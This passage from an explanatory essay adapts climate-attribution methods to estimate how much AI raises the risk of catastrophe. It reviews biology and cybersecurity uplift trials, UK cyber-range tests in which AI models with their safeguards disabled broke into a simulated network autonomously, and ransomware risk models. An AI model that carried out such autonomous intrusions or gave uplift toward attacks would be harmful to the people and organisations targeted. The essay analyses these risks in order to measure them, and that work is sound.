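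The American and Canadian results conflict less than they seem to. Even in the ADP data, total employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment hardly affects the total. A Canadian study of broad groups could easily miss a similar effect.

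However, the Canadian data weaken one part of the American fingerprint, the reduced hiring in exposed jobs. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people have had more trouble finding work there, not because more workers have left or lost their jobs. The reduced hiring began three years before ChatGPT, so it is not specific to generative AI. The difference between automating and assisting is more specific, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

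AI has probably contributed to the American gap, but its share is still unclear after three and a half years of monthly data on over 600 occupations, with older workers as an obvious comparison group. For catastrophes, researchers would have only a handful of events and no similar comparison group.

### The outages of November 2026

Even a striking cluster of failures needs such careful comparisons before it is attributed to AI. Within about a week in November 2026, technical problems hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. On 18 November, Mathis (2026) asked in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* whether AI was responsible. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the US government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or the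 work of criminals.

Independent events cluster more often than most people expect. Suppose large outages happen at random, on average 24 times a year. The chance of five or more in a week chosen in advance is about 1 in 8,500, but the chance that at least one seven-day period in a decade will contain five or more is about 23%. The second figure is the relevant one when a week gets attention because of its outages. Climate scientists face the same selection problem when they study a place because it has just had an extreme.

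AI could have contributed to the outages even though they were not linked. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI tools are finding new flaws and that organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers can use them, which can itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such patching, while Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. AI could therefore be raising the rate of outages across many organisations even if there are no attacks and the outages are unconnected.

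As in a storyline study, investigators can examine each outage to establish whether a patch caused it, whether AI had found the flaw the patch fixed, and whether the organisation would otherwise have tested the patch for longer. To find out whether the overall rate has risen, researchers would need a list of outages compiled under rules that did not change after November. They could then compare organisations that had to install many urgent patches with similar ones that did not.

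## Building the comparison world without AI

Climate scientists estimate how likely an event would be without human influence by removing that influence from a simulation. No simulation of society is good enough to do the same for AI, so researchers have tried partial substitutes. They have withheld AI from some people in experiments, tested AI systems on simulated computer networks, split attacks into steps, and asked experts how a new AI capability would change the risk of a catastrophe.

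### Trials with a control group

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly choose which participants may use AI, then compare how well the two groups do at a task. Uplift is the increase in success that AI brings. Because access is random, researchers can use the control group to estimate what would have happened without AI, but climate scientists have no comparable control group.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

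Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had little statistical power. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had more than tripled the success rate, to a little over 20%. Detecting a ratio of 1.4 would have taken about 1,200 people in each group.

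Like climate scientists who study moderate extremes, Hong and colleagues gained statistical power by using more common outcomes. They pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because people who fail an early step can't complete the later ones. AI probably helped a little, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

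Computer-based tests have shown a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and programming tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies and reports that AI made these novices 4.16 times as accurate. The laboratory trial used AI models from about the same period, so the difference probably comes mainly from the tasks. Practical skill matters more in a laboratory, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

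The cybersecurity trial *Beyond Automation* (2026) recruited 40 people for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a network with its owner's permission. To reduce noise, the researchers paired participants with similar experience. They then randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding assistant running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Experts rated the severity of the 128 weaknesses that participants found. When the same AI attacked the network alone, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine.

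Even a large and precise trial would estimate only part of the effect on catastrophe risk. The volunteers are not criminals, and the researchers decide how many people attempt the task, so the estimate is conditional on an attempt, as in the storyline approach. Withholding AI from one group also doesn't remove it from the rest of society, where defenders may be using it. The results also go out of date quickly. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 12 points between August 2025, when the laboratory trial ended, and June 2026.

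### Simulated networks

Some AI systems can now carry out a cyberattack without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike an easier range the institute used in April, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in.

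*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%. But it attacked the same network every time, so the sample size is one for estimating how often it could break into other companies' networks. More runs against that network would not increase this sample size, just as more runs of one climate model do not correct its errors.

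The conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If defenders had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, they would catch about 80% of attacks lasting 15.4 hours, but only about 43% of attacks lasting 5 hours and 18 minutes, the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

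Researchers can get more information from each run by counting completed steps, which show progress even before models can finish the whole attack. On the easier range in April, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and no earlier model had succeeded. A difference between 3 in 10 and 0 in 10 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

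Researchers would need to know how often attackers without AI succeed against the same network to turn such results into a probability ratio. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows only how two AI systems differ.

### A four-step example

A trial or cyber range usually covers only some of the steps towards a catastrophe. Analysts can combine such results by multiplying the success rates of all the steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, with success rates of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. An attempt then succeeds with probability

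0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If AI raises the second rate to 0.4 and the third to 0.3, the probability becomes

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006.

The probability ratio is 6 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.83. The two steps that AI doesn't affect cancel out of the ratio. If the last step's success rate were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ratio would still be 6, although an attempt would be only a tenth as likely to succeed.

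The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Probability ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises the second rate to 0.4 and the third to 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 6 | 0.83 |
| The third rate stays at 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.50 |
| The third rate rises to 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.90 |
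| Everyone who can do the third step can also do the second | 0.005 | 0.015 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Defenders also cut all four rates by a third | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 1.2 | 0.16 |

If the third success rate with AI could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 10. Real estimates can be even less certain. The interval from the laboratory trial runs from 0.24 to 2.62, an 11-fold range.

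Multiplying the rates is correct only if each rate applies to attackers who have completed the earlier steps. If researchers instead measured the second and third rates separately among all attackers, the same skilled people might account for the successes at both steps. In the extreme case, everyone who can do the third step can also do the second, so the chance of completing both is 0.1 without AI and 0.3 with it. The ratio is then only 3, and the attack is five times as likely to succeed without AI as multiplication suggests.

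AI may also lead to more attempts. If it triples their number, the expected number of successful attacks rises by a factor of 18. With 10 attempts a year before AI and 30 afterwards, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 1% to about 17%.

Defenders can use AI too, and small improvements at every step compound. If they cut all four success rates by a third, the ratio per attempt would fall from 6 to 1.2. A 40% cut would bring it to 0.8, so an attempt would be less likely to succeed than before AI.

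### Risk models for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of this kind, built in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. To calculate the probability of success, the researchers split each attack into steps and estimated how often each step would succeed if the previous one had.

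One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock their data and demand payment. For the world without AI, the researchers assumed 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks a year per group, a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million in damage a year.

They checked this baseline by scaling the groups' income up to the whole ransomware business, which gave about $600 million a year in ransoms. That is reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check is useful, but it tests only the world without AI, and it could miss errors in different factors that cancel out.

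To estimate the effect of AI, nine cybersecurity experts judged how each factor in the ransomware model would change if AI could solve particular test problems. For the other eight models, the researchers asked a language model to play five experts. When they compared the two approaches on the ransomware model, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, by more than a factor of ten in some cases, so the ratio depends heavily on who supplies the estimates.

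In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 increased expected damage. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the fall was an artefact. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

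Because the factors multiply, analysts can divide the increase between them by taking logarithms. In the four-step example, the third step accounts for log 3/log 6, or 61%, of the increase, and the second for the other 39%. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor dominated across their nine models. AI increased the number of attacks in some models and mainly increased their success or damage in others.

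The models leave out improvements in defence, which the four-step example suggests could reverse the result. They may also miss rare, very costly attacks, because the researchers asked experts for averages, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when estimating an average. Ordinary damage is volatile too. In one survey the researchers used, the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025, so a doubling caused by AI would be within the range of recent swings. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

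### From test questions to rare behaviour

Some risks come from an AI system's own behaviour, such as revealing dangerous information. A company might test a model on a thousand questions before release, but users then send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to predict behaviour too rare to appear in the tests.

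A language model can give different answers to the same question, so each question has some probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimated this probability for every test question, even if no harmful answer had appeared, and converted it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

They assumed that the highest scores have an exponential tail (a shape parameter of zero). Under that assumption, the score of the riskiest question rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

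Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions each have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the method's assumption, it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in rarity. For the riskiest of 100,000 questions, it is about 3.4, a chance of about 1 in 2,400.

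Jones and colleagues tested the method by predicting results for up to 90,000 questions from samples of 100 to 1,000. For the riskiest question, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

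These tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand questions to a billion would take six. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source. Real users may ask different questions, and people trying to misuse a model will change their questions until something works. The same concern applies to extrapolating from a fitted climate record to a new climate, except that the climate case has no adversary looking for weaknesses in the fit.

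The method estimates p₁, how often a behaviour will occur with AI. If the behaviour could not happen without AI, p₀ is zero and the fraction of attributable risk is automatically 1. The useful quantity is then how often the behaviour occurs and leads to harm. To estimate it, researchers would need a model of the steps from behaviour to harm.

### Forecasts with and without a capability

Experts can estimate the risk of a whole catastrophe directly, without modelling each step. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

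The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems by early 2026. These forecasts imply a probability ratio of 5 and a fraction of attributable risk of 0.8.

However, the 0.3% is not a forecast for a world without the capability. It is an average over worlds with and without it. If the experts thought there was a 10% chance that AI would reach this level in time, their forecast for a world where it did not, p₀, would satisfy

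0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × p₀,

which gives a p₀ of about 0.17% and a ratio of 9. This is only a rough correction, because medians do not average exactly in this way. The ratio also covers more than the test itself. In a world where AI matches virologists by early 2026, it has probably advanced quickly in other ways too, and those advances could also affect the risk.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, the risk should since have risen to around 1.5%.

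A later survey did not find such a rise. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, after o3 had passed the test, how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. The median was again 0.3%. The respondents were a different group, about two-fifths of them general forecasters, and some may have expected safeguards to help. But the result suggests caution about treating a conditional forecast as a measured effect.

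The same 77 people also predicted the results of the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it; the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. They overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, although they had underestimated how soon it would do well on a written test. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of outbreak risk, nine raised it and the rest left it unchanged.

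Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. AI raised the success rate fivefold in this scenario, but the median outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, a factor of 2.3. This may be because novices account for only part of the risk, since the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents. If novices accounted for a third of the risk and AI multiplied that third by five, the total would rise by a factor of 2.3.

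Conditional forecasts can also cover responses to AI. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

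### What a scenario can establish

The physical laws in a climate model also hold in a cooler world, but no comparable law determines how people respond to AI. When one kind of attack becomes easier, criminals may switch to it from another, and companies may improve their defences against it. A success rate measured before these reactions may be wrong afterwards.

Catastrophes are also too rare for researchers to check the final risk estimates against observed events. If the annual risk of a large epidemic had risen from exactly 0.3% to 1.5%, researchers counting epidemics would need about 370 years of data to detect the change with 80% power. They can test parts of a risk model much sooner. For example, they could use a model built on data up to 2025 to predict the number of successful ransomware attacks in 2026, or check whether success on cyber ranges predicts success in authorised tests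 on real companies. Accurate predictions would support the estimates for common attacks but provide little evidence about the largest ones.

Analysts can still make a conditional claim. In the four-step example, if attackers try as often as before, defences stay the same and AI raises the two success rates as assumed, then each attempt is six times as likely to succeed. As with a storyline study of a flood, this doesn't establish whether the overall risk has risen, or by how much.

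A scenario can also put an upper limit on the effect of AI. If AI made the second and third steps certain to succeed, the first and last would still stop 95% of attempts, so the ratio per attempt could not exceed 50. It could go higher only if AI also helped with the first or last step, so those two would be the most useful to test next.
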